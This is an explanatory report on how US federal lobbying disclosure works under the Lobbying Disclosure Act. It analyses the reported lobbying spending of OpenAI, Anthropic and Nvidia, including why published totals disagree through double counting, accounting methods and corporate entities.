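# Federal Lobbying by Frontier AI Developers: Spending, Teams and Reported Positions

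## What US law requires companies to report about lobbying

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 (LDA) requires organisations whose lobbying of the US federal government exceeds certain minimums to register with Congress and report on their lobbying every three months. The Clerk of the House of Representatives and the Secretary of the Senate collect the reports and publish them online. The act does not limit what a company spends or asks for. Congress wanted the public to know who was paying to influence federal decisions, and found that earlier disclosure laws had not worked, partly because they were unclear about who had to register. A 2007 amendment replaced twice-yearly reports with quarterly ones.

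OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, build some of the most capable general-purpose AI models, and both had almost no registered lobbying in 2022. Nvidia is included with them because it designs the chips that most such models run on, so federal decisions about who may buy those chips also affect who can train advanced AI. Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which had large Washington operations years earlier, offer a comparison. Lobbying firms took in almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Microsoft, Meta and Google led, while OpenAI and Anthropic had some of the biggest increases.

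### Who has to register

The duty to register depends on three definitions in Title 2 of the U.S. Code: covered official, lobbying contact and lobbyist.

In Congress, the covered officials are members and the staff of members, committees and party leaders. The executive branch list is narrower, covering the President and Vice President, everyone in the Executive Office of the President, senior appointees on the five levels of the Executive Schedule, military officers of one-star rank and above, and the lower-ranking political appointees known as Schedule C employees. Most career civil servants are not covered. Members of the Senior Executive Service, the top career grade, are covered only if they also hold a listed post, according to the Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025). A company's engineers could therefore discuss chip licences with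 a career specialist at the Commerce Department for months without making a lobbying contact.

A lobbying contact is an oral, written or electronic communication to a covered official on a client's behalf. It must concern federal legislation, a federal rule, executive order or other policy, the running of a federal program (including contracts, permits and licences), or a nomination that needs Senate confirmation. The statute lists nineteen exceptions, including testimony to a congressional committee, written comments in a public proceeding, speeches, articles, and written answers to an official's request for specific information. Much of what AI companies tell the government in public is therefore not a lobbying contact, though the Clerk and Secretary treat even an excepted communication as lobbying activity if it supports a later contact.

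A person is a lobbyist if a client pays them for services that include more than one lobbying contact and they spend at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying activities over a three-month period. Lobbying activities include the contacts and the planning, research and background work that support them. The Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate give the example of a law firm with two lawyers working for one client. One speaks to officials but spends only 15 percent of her time for the client on lobbying activities. The other spends 25 percent but speaks to no officials. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm need not register, however much the client pays it.

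Registration also depends on a dollar threshold. Since 1 January 2025, an organisation with its own lobbyists has had to register once its lobbying expenses exceed, or are likely to exceed, $16,000 in a quarter. For a lobbying firm, the threshold is $3,500 in quarterly income from a given client. The next inflation adjustment comes on 1 January 2029, according to the Clerk of the House's *Notices and Announcements*. The dollar thresholds hardly matter for companies of this size, since $16,000 would not cover one lobbyist's salary for the quarter. The 20 percent test determines which people appear on the public record. If none of a company's employees meet that test, the company does not register, and only the lobbying firms it hires do.

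Registration is due within 45 days, on a form called the LD-1. A typical example is Akin Gump's *Lobbying Registration* (2023), which the law firm filed when it took on OpenAI as a client. The registration took effect on 21 November 2023, and the firm signed the form 31 days later. The form names four lobbyists and gives past government posts for three of them, because the act requires a registrant to list any covered position that a lobbyist held in the previous 20 years. Under specific issues, Akin Gump wrote only "Legislation and regulation related to artificial intelligence." The Clerk of the House's *Page Two*, which contains the official instructions for that line, tells registrants to be specific but brief. Its examples of what to include are particular bills and executive actions.

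### OpenAI's report for the fourth quarter of 2025

A registered company must file a quarterly activity report, the LD-2, within 20 days of the end of each quarter. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) covers October to December 2025, and the company signed it on the deadline, 20 January 2026.

On the first page, line 1 gives the registrant, OpenAI OpCo, LLC, of San Francisco. Line 7 gives the same company as the client, because this is an in-house report and an organisation that lobbies for itself counts as its own client. When an outside firm lobbies for OpenAI, the firm files a separate LD-2 with its own name on line 1 and OpenAI's on line 7.

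Lobbying firms report income on line 12, and organisations like OpenAI report expenses on line 13, where OpenAI entered $890,000. The act calls for a good-faith estimate rounded to the nearest $10,000, so the company's unrounded figure was between $885,000 and $895,000. On line 14, filers state which of three accounting methods they used. Method A follows the LDA's definitions, while Method C follows section 162(e) of the tax code and can produce a different total for the same work.

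The rest of the substance is in lines 15 to 18, which the filer repeats on a new page for each general subject. Filers choose subjects from a fixed list of three-letter issue codes. The list has no code for artificial intelligence, so AI companies spread the topic over older headings. OpenAI used three of them:

| Issue code (line 15) | Specific issues (line 16) | Bodies contacted (line 17) | Lobbyists (line 18) |
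|---|---|---|---|
| CPI, computer industry | Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright | Senate, House, White House Office | Meghan Dorn, Justin Oswald, Chan Park, Matt Rimkunas |
| CPT, copyright, patent and trademark | Artificial intelligence, copyright | Senate, House | Meghan Dorn, Matt Rimkunas |
| SCI, science and technology | Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, privacy | Senate, House, White House Office, Commerce Department, Labor Department | Meghan Dorn, Justin Oswald, Chan Park, Matt Rimkunas |

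The filing shows that four OpenAI employees lobbied, two of them on copyright, and that the company reported contacts with agencies beyond the White House only under science and technology. The column for past government posts is blank for all four, but they may still have worked in government, since a filer has to list those posts only the first time a lobbyist appears for a client.

The Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate ask filers to select the most specific agency available on line 17, but OpenAI listed whole departments. The Commerce Department includes both the bureau that administers export controls and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and an entry for "Commerce" does not distinguish between them.

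None of the three pages lists a bill number. The U.S. Code (2021) requires filers to list the specific issues they lobbied on, including bill numbers and executive actions "to the maximum extent practicable". The Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate interpret this strictly. They say that filers who lobbied on a bill must give its number and explain the client's interest clearly enough for the public to understand without looking anything up, but they acknowledge that their guidance lacks the force of law. The entry "Artificial intelligence, copyright" doesn't show whether OpenAI's lobbyists discussed particular bills and left them out, or spent the quarter on AI policy in general or on proposals not yet introduced, which would have no number to list.

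The remaining lines cover foreign owners with an interest in the issues, changes to the registration, and whether any listed lobbyist has a conviction for bribery, fraud or similar offences. Companies report political contributions twice a year on a separate form, the LD-203.

### What the form leaves out

An LD-2 report gives a single spending total, however many subjects it covers. OpenAI's $890,000 covers all three of its issue codes, and the report doesn't show how much went to copyright or cybersecurity. This matters much less for OpenAI, whose subject lines all begin with artificial intelligence, than for a company like Amazon or Microsoft, which also lobbies on many issues that have little to do with AI. Researchers who want an AI figure often count mentions instead. *Generative Influence*, from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, found 3,570 lobbyists working on AI issues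 in 2025, relying mainly on filings that mention "AI" or "artificial intelligence". Such a count shows how widespread AI lobbying is but not how much effort goes into it, because a lobbyist who raised AI once counts the same as one who worked on nothing else.

Companies also don't have to report which side they took. ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a page drawn from the filings of an outside firm, lists four AI bills by number, including the CREATE AI Act of 2023 and a bill sponsored by Senator Amy Klobuchar against deceptive AI in elections. The entry doesn't show whether OpenAI wanted any of the four passed, amended or stopped. The act requires issues and bill numbers but not positions, so the omission is not evasion by the firm. Even the model entry in the official guidance, on "all provisions relating to environmental restoration" in a defence spending bill, doesn't show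 whether the client wanted more money or less. Some filers volunteer their position. One report for the fourth quarter of 2025, copied on Congress.wiki's *2025 fourth_quarter Filing*, describes its work as lobbying "in support of" named measures. For most companies, though, readers have to look for the position in other sources, such as public letters, testimony or press statements.

The form also has no place for the names of the officials contacted, the dates or the number of contacts. Line 17 records that OpenAI contacted the Senate, but the entry would be the same for one meeting with one senator's aide as for 200 meetings with members of every committee.

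Finally, the reports don't name staff who spend less than a fifth of their time lobbying, which can include the most senior person in the company. The Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate give the example of a defence contractor's chief executive who flies to Washington to discuss a contract with a covered official. The company must count the plane ticket and a share of the executive's salary in its lobbying expenses, but it does not list the executive as a lobbyist. The same rule applies to a research assistant who writes the talking points. In June 2026, after President Trump signed an executive order on voluntary government testing of AI models, an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that chief executive Sam Altman would meet administration officials and lawmakers of both parties, according to *Sam Altman*, a profile by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group. Unless Altman meets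 the 20 percent threshold, such meetings appear in LDA reports only as an unitemised part of a quarterly total.

### How accurate the reports are

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, checks a sample of reports every year. For its *2025 Lobbying Disclosure*, published on 30 June 2026, GAO drew 101 LD-2 reports at random from the 71,497 that lobbyists filed for the year to June 2025, leaving out those with no activity or less than $5,000. It interviewed each filer and asked for documents to support the main entries.

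Filers were best able to document their income or expenses, which they could do for an estimated 94 percent of reports. In only about 2 percent of those, the documents differed from the reported amount by $10,000 or more. Filers could support all their issue codes for 87 percent of reports and every lobbyist named for 80 percent. They could document reported contact with the Senate 84 percent of the time, with the House 82 percent and with federal agencies 81 percent. These estimates have margins of error of up to 10 percentage points, or 14 for the agencies. The weakest result was for lobbyists' past government jobs, which may not have been properly disclosed in about 22 percent of reports, plus or minus 9 points. Filers amended nine of the 101 reports after GAO contacted them.

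It is uncertain how far this applies to AI companies. The sample contains no report by or for OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta, Google, Microsoft or Amazon. Judging by the names GAO lists, only 11 of the 101 reports came from organisations lobbying on their own behalf, including Intel and the software company C3.ai. The other 90 came from outside firms, which can often prove their income with a client's invoice. A company reporting its own expenses has to estimate how much of its employees' time and overhead went into lobbying. The 94 percent rate is based mostly on outside firms' reports of their fees, so it is weak evidence about such estimates.

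The law also does not require GAO to look for lobbyists who never registered or to check whether a report covers all the lobbying that took place, and its auditors did neither. A company that described its work vaguely would pass the audit if its records matched the description.

Enforcement mostly involves getting lobbyists to file missing reports. When a registrant does not answer a written notice within 60 days, the Clerk and Secretary refer the case to the US Attorney for the District of Columbia, who can seek civil penalties of up to $200,000 per violation or, in criminal cases, up to five years in prison. That office had received 12,391 referrals for the filing years 2016 to 2025, all for reports that lobbyists had not filed. By December 2025, lobbyists had filed the missing reports in about 46 percent of those cases. The office's officials reported no civil or criminal action against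 any lobbyist under the act in 2025.

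## How a company's total is calculated, and why published totals disagree

Published figures for the same company and quarter can differ by hundreds of thousands of dollars, even when all the publishers use the same federal reports. This is usually because they add up different things, and some count the same money twice. Spotting these problems requires knowing what a company includes in the single expense figure on line 13 of its quarterly report.

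### What goes into an in-house total

The figure on line 13 should cover everything the company spent on federal lobbying in the quarter. Under guidance from the Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate, this includes pay for the time employees spend on lobbying activities, office overhead, and payments to outside vendors, including lobbying firms.

Trade association dues are the other component. Companies such as Meta and Google belong to associations that lobby for their members, and each member's total includes the part of its dues that pays for this lobbying. The association also reports the same lobbying in its own filing.

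Suppose a company spends $400,000 in a quarter on salaries for lobbying time, $100,000 on overhead, $300,000 on two outside firms and $50,000 on the lobbying share of its dues. It reports $850,000. The form has no place to list the four components, so a reader can't tell from the total whether the company has a large staff and no outside firms or a small staff and several outside firms.

### Methods A and C

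The U.S. Senate's *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026) offers Method B, alongside Methods A and C, for certain nonprofits that already calculate lobbying expenses for the tax authorities. Method C serves the same purpose for businesses, which must calculate their lobbying costs because section 162(e) of the tax code bars them from deducting those costs from taxable income. Congress let them report the tax figure to avoid a second calculation.

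The tax code has a different idea of lobbying from the disclosure act:

| Type of spending | Method A (LDA) | Method C (section 162(e)) |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying Congress on legislation | Counts | Counts |
| Lobbying state legislatures and local councils | Does not count | Counts |
| Grassroots campaigns that urge the public to press lawmakers | Generally does not count | Counts |
| Lobbying the executive branch on its own decisions | Counts for a long list of officials, including all five levels of the Executive Schedule and Schedule C appointees | Counts for a short list: the President, Vice President, White House Office staff, cabinet-level officials and their immediate deputies, and the top two officers of other units in the Executive Office of the President |

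A company that uses Method C reports the whole tax figure, including any state and grassroots spending, so its federal report can include money it spent in Sacramento or Albany. Method C can also produce a lower figure than Method A, because it covers fewer executive branch officials. For example, an under secretary heads the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls. A meeting with that official about a chip licence counts under Method A but generally not under Method C, because an under secretary ranks below the cabinet secretary's immediate deputy.

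OpenAI and Anthropic use Method A, and Nvidia uses Method C. For the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported $1.56 million and Nvidia (2026) reported $1.29 million. The two figures cover overlapping but different activities, and neither report contains enough detail to convert one into the other. Nvidia's figure would be too high for a fair comparison if the company spent heavily on state lobbying that quarter, and too low if its lobbyists mostly met with Commerce Department officials below the top rank.

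In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia reported $2.15 million and Anthropic reported $2.11 million. Because the two companies used different definitions, the $40,000 gap, about 2 percent, is too small to show which spent more on federal lobbying. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic is safer, though both companies' figures are estimates and exclude spending on lobbying state legislatures.

### How the same fee gets counted twice

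When a company hires a lobbying firm, the fee appears both in the firm's reported income and in the company's in-house expenses. In the example above, the two outside firms would report $300,000 between them. Someone who searched the database for the company's name and added up every report would get $1.15 million, although the company spent $850,000.

Adding trade associations causes a similar overlap. *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), by Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, combines the spending of 11 technology companies with that of their leading associations. Two of these associations, TechNet and NetChoice, together spent $500,000 in the second quarter of 2026. Some of that money probably came from dues paid by companies in the same total, but the effect is small compared with the half-year figure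 of $41.8 million.

Outside firms' income is still useful for periods when a company had hired them but had not yet registered itself. Anthropic's in-house registration took effect on 19 March 2024, so the only record of its lobbying in 2023 is the income its outside firms reported, and counting that income duplicates nothing. Nvidia files its current reports under a registration dated 31 March 2025, so the $640,000 usually given for its lobbying in 2024 is most likely outside firms' income too.

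### The third quarter of 2026: $5.8 million or $7.5 million

The largest disagreement concerns the most recent quarter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an article from the news division of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). The three companies' in-house reports add up to $5.79 million ($2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI). The Verge, a technology news site, counted $5.8 million, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026).

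Infobae (2026), an Argentine news site, noticed the $1.7 million gap and attributed it to accounting methods, since Nvidia reports under the tax code and the other two companies under the disclosure act. Different methods can't explain the gap, because they affect the number each company enters on its form, and the three reported numbers add up to $5.79 million whichever methods produced them. The difference in methods is still a reason to be careful when comparing Nvidia with Anthropic.

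Amended reports are also unlikely to explain the difference. They would have had to raise the three companies' combined spending by almost 30 percent by 21 October, when POGO published its article. Exame was still relaying the lower total on 23 October.

Double counting fits much better. POGO says its figures come from a review of new disclosures. It reported that spending rose 23 percent from the second quarter of 2026 and 61 percent from the third quarter of 2025. Dividing $7.5 million by 1.23 and by 1.61 gives the totals it used for those earlier quarters, which are shown in the middle column.

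| Quarter | Total implied by POGO's figures | Sum of in-house reports | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $4.7 million | about $3.8 million | about $0.8 million |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $6.1 million | $4.4 million | $1.7 million |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $7.5 million | $5.8 million | $1.7 million |

The in-house sum for the second quarter of 2026 uses the amounts in Issue One's analysis. For the third quarter of 2025, it combines $1.9 million for Nvidia and just over $1 million for Anthropic, both from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), with $920,000 for OpenAI. POGO's total is higher every time, which is more consistent with POGO having added outside firms' income throughout than with an error in one quarter.

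The figures for Nvidia suggest the same. Infobae's article on POGO's analysis put Nvidia's spending at $6.04 million for the first nine months of 2026, which is $1.35 million more than the total in Nvidia's in-house reports, $4.69 million. Infobae also reported that Nvidia's spending grew 53.5 percent between the second and third quarters, but the in-house reports show a rise of 72 percent, from $1.25 million to $2.15 million. Both of Infobae's figures can be roughly explained if Nvidia also paid outside firms about $450,000 a quarter, which would add $1.35 million over the nine months and reduce the rise to 53 percent.

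The same applies to 2025. Infobae put Nvidia's total at $6 million, while *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, put it at $4.9 million. The $1.1 million difference is close to what Nvidia seems to have paid outside firms that year. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, which counted only payments to outside firms, reported that the Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists just over $1 million for AI-related work in 2025, "rivaling" Nvidia's spending.

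The case for double counting is weaker for OpenAI and Anthropic. If Nvidia's outside firms account for about $450,000 of the third-quarter gap, OpenAI's and Anthropic's must account for about $1.26 million, more than twice what the two companies appear to have been paying per quarter in late 2025. Such an increase is possible, since both were among the biggest buyers of AI lobbying from outside firms in early 2026, according to *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026). Double counting is therefore the likely but unproven explanation for POGO's total. If it is correct, the reports that outside firms filed for the three companies that quarter should show about $1.7 million in income.

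The choice of total also affects the growth rate. The companies' in-house reports show spending rising 31 percent from the second quarter to the third and about 50 percent over the year, while POGO gives increases of 23 percent and 61 percent for the same periods.

### OpenAI in 2023 and Anthropic in late 2025

Published figures for OpenAI's first year of lobbying include both $260,000 and $380,000. The lower figure is the in-house total shown on Ithildin, an anonymous website that lists OpenAI's reports by quarter. Because the site is anonymous, its numbers need checking. Its quarterly figures and the $890,000 that OpenAI reported for the last quarter of 2025 do add up to the $5.01 million the site gives for in-house spending from 2023 to 2025. Including three outside firms, DLA Piper, Akin Gump and Miller Strategies, brings the site's total to about $6.95 million.

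*AI Giants Anthropic and Open AI Supercharged Lobbying Spending Under Trump* (2026), by the environmental group Food & Water Watch, provides a second check. It reports that OpenAI's lobbying spending rose 98.5 percent from the last five quarters of the Biden administration to the first five after Donald Trump took office. The earlier period begins with the last quarter of 2023, the first for which OpenAI filed an in-house report. Using $260,000 for that quarter gives totals of $2.02 million and $4.01 million, a rise of 98.5 percent. Using $380,000 would give a rise of 87 percent.

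The higher figure comes from a Financial Times analysis summarised in PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025). The extra $120,000 is a plausible amount for outside firms' fees, since Akin Gump began working for OpenAI in November 2023. Some of it may not be double-counted, because OpenAI's in-house total would exclude any fees from before it registered itself. The same analysis put OpenAI's spending for the first half of 2025 at $1.8 million, while its in-house reports totalled $1.18 million. By then OpenAI was filing every quarter, so adding outside firms' income would count those fees twice.

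A year later the newspaper seems to have counted differently. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) relays a Financial Times figure of $2.22 million for OpenAI in the first half of 2026, which matches the in-house reports. Anyone who compared the newspaper's two half-year figures would conclude that OpenAI's spending had risen 23 percent. On in-house totals it rose 88 percent, which agrees with the newspaper's own description of spending as having nearly doubled. (PYMNTS gives the earlier period as the first half of 2022, when OpenAI had no registered lobbying. The first half of 2025 fits the numbers.)

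Published totals for Anthropic disagree for the last quarter of 2025. Its in-house total was $840,000, while the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* gives $1.1 million. The $260,000 difference is about what a company might pay several outside firms in three months, so their fees may explain it, but one quarter is weak evidence.

A better check uses the Examiner's longer total, which is just over $5.1 million for Anthropic from 2023 to the end of 2025. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $3.1 million in 2025, and Food & Water Watch's growth rate for the company implies about $800,000 in 2024. Together, these make $3.9 million in in-house spending, about $1.2 million less than the Examiner's total. The Examiner also reports that since 2023 Anthropic had paid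 nearly $1 million to two lobbying firms founded by Republicans and roughly $250,000 to Tower 19, which is aligned with Democrats. Those fees add up to about $1.2 million, roughly the same as the difference.

So the Examiner's total almost certainly adds the firms' income to the in-house reports. This counts that income twice, except for $210,000 from 2023, before Anthropic filed its own reports. With each payment counted once, Anthropic spent about $4.1 million on lobbying over the three years, a fifth less than the published $5.1 million.

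### Amended and late reports

A filer that discovers a mistake submits a corrected report and ticks a box on line 9 to mark it as an amendment. The new version replaces the old one for that quarter, but the public database keeps both. Adding up every report under a company's name can therefore count a quarter twice, and an article from the week of the deadline may give a figure the company has since corrected. OpenAI has amended at least two reports, for the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, according to Ithildin.

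Late reports cause smaller discrepancies. Journalists and advocacy groups often publish within a day or two of the deadline, when some reports are not yet online. Issue One raised its total for the first half of 2026 by $740,000 after the report from TikTok's American joint venture appeared on the Senate's website. Two copies of POGO's article give the same total of $7.5 million but slightly different increases: 23 and 61 percent in one, 22 and nearly 60 percent in the other. A change of about $50,000 in the second-quarter total would move the first percentage by a point, and an amended or late report could easily account for that.

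Some errors don't come from the reports. Issue One's subheading puts spending by the companies and associations at $41.8 million between April and June, but the text gives the same amount for January to June. The longer period is correct, since $41.8 million over 181 days is about $231,000 a day, in line with the headline.

### Google or Alphabet

Large companies often lobby through more than one legal entity. Each entity that employs its own lobbyists and exceeds the threshold files a separate report, and the database doesn't combine these reports into a total for the parent company.

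Axios reported that Google spent $3.57 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, while Issue One reported $5.3 million for Alphabet, Google's parent. For the first quarter, Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) put Google's spending at $2.9 million, while the Tech Oversight Project's *$653 million in Campaign Contributions, Armies of Lobbyists* cited an Issue One count of $4.1 million for Alphabet.

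Issue One more likely created these gaps by adding reports from Alphabet's businesses besides Google, such as the self-driving car company Waymo, than by adding outside firms' income. If it had added that income, its figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia would also exceed the in-house reports, and they don't. Adding reports from other parts of a company may also explain why Issue One reported about $3 million for Microsoft in the second quarter, while Axios reported $2.69 million.

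Separate entities' spending can be added together as long as each report covers different spending. Whether it should be depends on the question. The Alphabet figure is the right one for the whole corporation's presence in Washington, although it may include lobbying on vehicle safety that has little to do with Google's AI models. The choice makes a large difference to comparisons. Meta spent $5.99 million that quarter. Google spent 40 percent less than that, and Alphabet about 12 percent less.

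Younger companies can have the same problem on a smaller scale. Bloomberg Government had to combine reports under two names, OpenAI LLC and OpenAI OpCo LLC, to total OpenAI's payments to outside firms. For Google, it combined reports under Google Client Services LLC, Google LLC and Google Cloud.

### What Bloomberg Government's $130 million measures

The most widely quoted figure for the whole field, almost $130 million for AI lobbying in 2025, is calculated differently from any company's total. Bloomberg Government added up the income that lobbying firms reported from clients for AI-related work and left out every report that a company filed for itself. The figure therefore includes what OpenAI paid firms such as Akin Gump, but not the salaries of OpenAI's own lobbyists.

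Bloomberg Government's data covers only payments to outside firms. This avoids double counting, because each fee enters the total once, as the firm reports it, but it also changes how organizations rank. The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers ranks above Anthropic in the data. Anthropic reported $3.1 million in lobbying expenses that year, most of which would not appear there.

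The figure understates AI lobbying in one respect, because it omits in-house staff at every company. It also excludes advice that falls short of registered lobbying. Bloomberg Government gives the example of TurbineOne, a defence company that pays the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners to help with its message on AI. Forbes Tate is not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so it does not disclose those fees.

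In another respect, the figure is too high. Bloomberg Government searched for AI-related reports using keywords that include "artificial intelligence" and "large language model" but also "robotics", "big data", "internet of things" and "smart glasses". Reports do not divide the money by subject, so a firm's report of $100,000 earned lobbying mainly on taxes could count in full if it mentioned autonomous vehicles once. Bloomberg Government acknowledges that some of the money may not relate to AI.

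Bloomberg Government's later figures are also hard to compare with its earlier ones. Its analysis for 2025 put the fourth quarter at a record $37.2 million. In June 2026, Oprysko reported a newer Bloomberg Government analysis that put the first quarter of 2026 at more than $53 million, up 36 percent from a year earlier. That implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, which is more than the record reported for the fourth. Bloomberg Government must have changed its keywords, its data or both between the two analyses. The 36 percent rise is meaningful if both quarters come from the newer analysis, but comparing $53 million with $37.2 million would exaggerate the growth.

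### The counting rule

From here on, a company's lobbying spending means the expenses on line 13 of its in-house report, in the latest amended version. That figure should already include fees to outside firms, so their income is not added to it. For quarters before the company itself registered, the outside firms' income is used instead and labelled as such.

Figures for Google exclude Alphabet's other businesses unless the text names Alphabet. Nvidia's totals follow Method C, so small differences between its totals and those of OpenAI or Anthropic do not count as evidence of which company spent more. If only a combined figure like POGO's is available, it is labeled as combined and not compared with in-house totals.

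## How spending grew at OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia reported $5.79 million in lobbying expenses for the third quarter of 2026. Two years earlier, only OpenAI and Anthropic filed in-house reports, which totaled $650,000. OpenAI's spending has grown fairly steadily since late 2023. Most of Anthropic's growth came in two jumps. Nvidia's spending has fallen in four quarters and risen in two.

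### Who was lobbying in 2022

In July 2026, Issue One wrote that none of the three companies had federal lobbyists four years earlier. This is right for OpenAI and Anthropic, which both started federal lobbying in 2023. For Nvidia, it is true of July 2022 at best. Tiber Creek Group, a Washington lobbying firm, registered as Nvidia's lobbyist with effect from 26 October 2022, nineteen days after the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The registration listed international trade and national security as its subjects, according to ProPublica's *Lobbying by NVIDIA Corporation*. The firm's fourth-quarter report lists the House and the Commerce Department among the bodies it contacted.

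Nvidia may also have hired lobbyists before October 2022, but any lobbying then was on a small scale. Legis1, a service that tracks Congress, counted 44 disclosures for the company since 2015 and put its total spending at $5.31 million. Nvidia's in-house reports for the first nine months of 2025 account for $3.46 million of that. The remaining $1.85 million includes $640,000 for 2024.

The 2022 baseline is therefore zero for OpenAI and Anthropic, and close to zero for Nvidia. Nvidia was paying two outside firms $80,000 each per quarter in early 2024, so two months of one firm's time in 2022 probably cost tens of thousands of dollars.

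### First registrations

| Company | First outside firm | First in-house registration |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | DLA Piper, 2 October 2023 | 3 October 2023 |
| Anthropic | By the third quarter of 2023 | 19 March 2024 |
| Nvidia | Tiber Creek Group, 26 October 2022, if not earlier | 31 March 2025 |

OpenAI hired an outside firm and its first in-house lobbyist at almost the same time. The lobbyist, Chan Park, had been Microsoft's senior director of congressional affairs. Bloomberg Law found no lobbying of Congress by OpenAI in federal disclosures before that quarter. But DLA Piper had already been helping chief executive Sam Altman prepare for a Senate hearing since at least the spring of 2023, according to *OpenAI registers to lobby* (2023), an item from a Politico newsletter. A firm can help prepare testimony without registering because testimony to a committee is not a lobbying contact.

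Anthropic relied on outside firms for its first year of lobbying. Axios (2023) reported that it spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of 2023, and its firms' income from the company for the whole year was about $210,000. Anthropic registered to lobby on its own behalf in March 2024, and Issue One counts its lobbying only from then.

Nvidia was the last of the three to register in-house lobbyists, although it had used outside lobbyists the longest. Its registration took effect on the final day of the first quarter of 2025, and it reported $940,000 for that quarter. Nearly all of that money must have paid for work done before that date. It is unclear how much similar work Nvidia's employees did in 2024. If none of them met the 20 percent test that year, the cost of their time would not appear in any lobbying report.

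### Spending by quarter

The table shows the expenses each company reported for itself, in the latest version of each report.

| Quarter | OpenAI | Anthropic | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2023 | $260,000 | outside firms only | outside firms only |
| Q1 2024 | $340,000 | $100,000 | outside firms only |
| Q2 2024 | $480,000 (amended) | $150,000 | outside firms only |
| Q3 2024 | $430,000 | $220,000 | outside firms only |
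| Q4 2024 | $510,000 | $250,000 | outside firms only |
| Q1 2025 | $560,000 (amended) | $360,000 | $940,000 (amended) |
| Q2 2025 | $620,000 | $920,000 (amended) | $620,000 |
| Q3 2025 | $920,000 | $1.01 million | $1.90 million (amended) |
| Q4 2025 | $890,000 | $840,000 | $1.46 million (apparently amended) |
| Q1 2026 | $1.02 million | $1.56 million | $1.29 million |
| Q2 2026 | $1.20 million | $1.97 million | $1.25 million |
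| Q3 2026 | $1.53 million | $2.11 million | $2.15 million |

OpenAI's figures up to the end of 2025 come from Ithildin's *OpenAI*, the anonymous compilation, and match the Revolving Door Project's total of $5.01 million for those years. Its first-quarter 2026 figure is the half-year total of $2.22 million, which PYMNTS relayed from the Financial Times, minus the $1.2 million reported for the second quarter. Anthropic's figures up to early 2026 come from LegiList, a site that republishes federal filings. Nvidia's 2025 figures come from Axios and from Quiver Quantitative, a financial data site that posts new filings. The third-quarter 2026 figures come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

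Where both versions of an amended report are available, the changes are small. Anthropic raised its figure for the second quarter of 2025 from $910,000 to $920,000. Nvidia first reported $1.44 million for the fourth quarter of 2025, then $1.46 million in a later filing that Quiver Quantitative posted in spring 2026. Congress.wiki also lists amended Nvidia reports for the first and third quarters of 2025. Nvidia's amounts in the table for the first three quarters of that year total $3.46 million, which matches Legis1's figure, so those amendments probably changed the spending little or not at all.

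Anthropic's first figure, $100,000, may not cover a full quarter because the company's registration took effect less than two weeks before the end of March 2024. Using it as the baseline could therefore overstate growth.

News coverage of these reports has mostly been about record spending, and all three companies set a record in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI has set one in nine of the eleven quarters since its first report, Anthropic in nine of ten, and Nvidia in only two of six. A record from Nvidia is therefore a better sign that something has changed.

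The order of the three companies also changes from quarter to quarter. In 2024 OpenAI spent more than twice as much as Anthropic. Anthropic first overtook OpenAI in the second quarter of 2025, fell slightly behind at the end of that year and has led OpenAI since. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) reported on the second quarter of 2026, when the two AI developers together spent $3.17 million and Nvidia spent $1.25 million. Anthropic alone spent more than Nvidia that quarter, while OpenAI spent $50,000 less than Nvidia. In the next quarter, Nvidia reported spending more than either developer.

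### Growth rates and the low base

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $260,000 (one quarter) | about $210,000 (outside firms) | outside firms only |
| 2024 | $1.76 million | $720,000 | $640,000 (outside firms) |
| 2025 | $2.99 million | $3.13 million | $4.92 million |
| January to September 2026 | $3.75 million | $5.64 million | $4.69 million |
| Growth, 2024 to 2025 | 70% | 335% | not comparable |
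| Growth, first nine months of 2025 to the same months of 2026 | 79% | 146% | 36% |

From the start of 2024 to September 2026 the three companies spent about $28 million, half of it in the first nine months of 2026. (Infobae gives $37 million for the same period, a total that comes from POGO and probably counts some outside firms' fees twice.)

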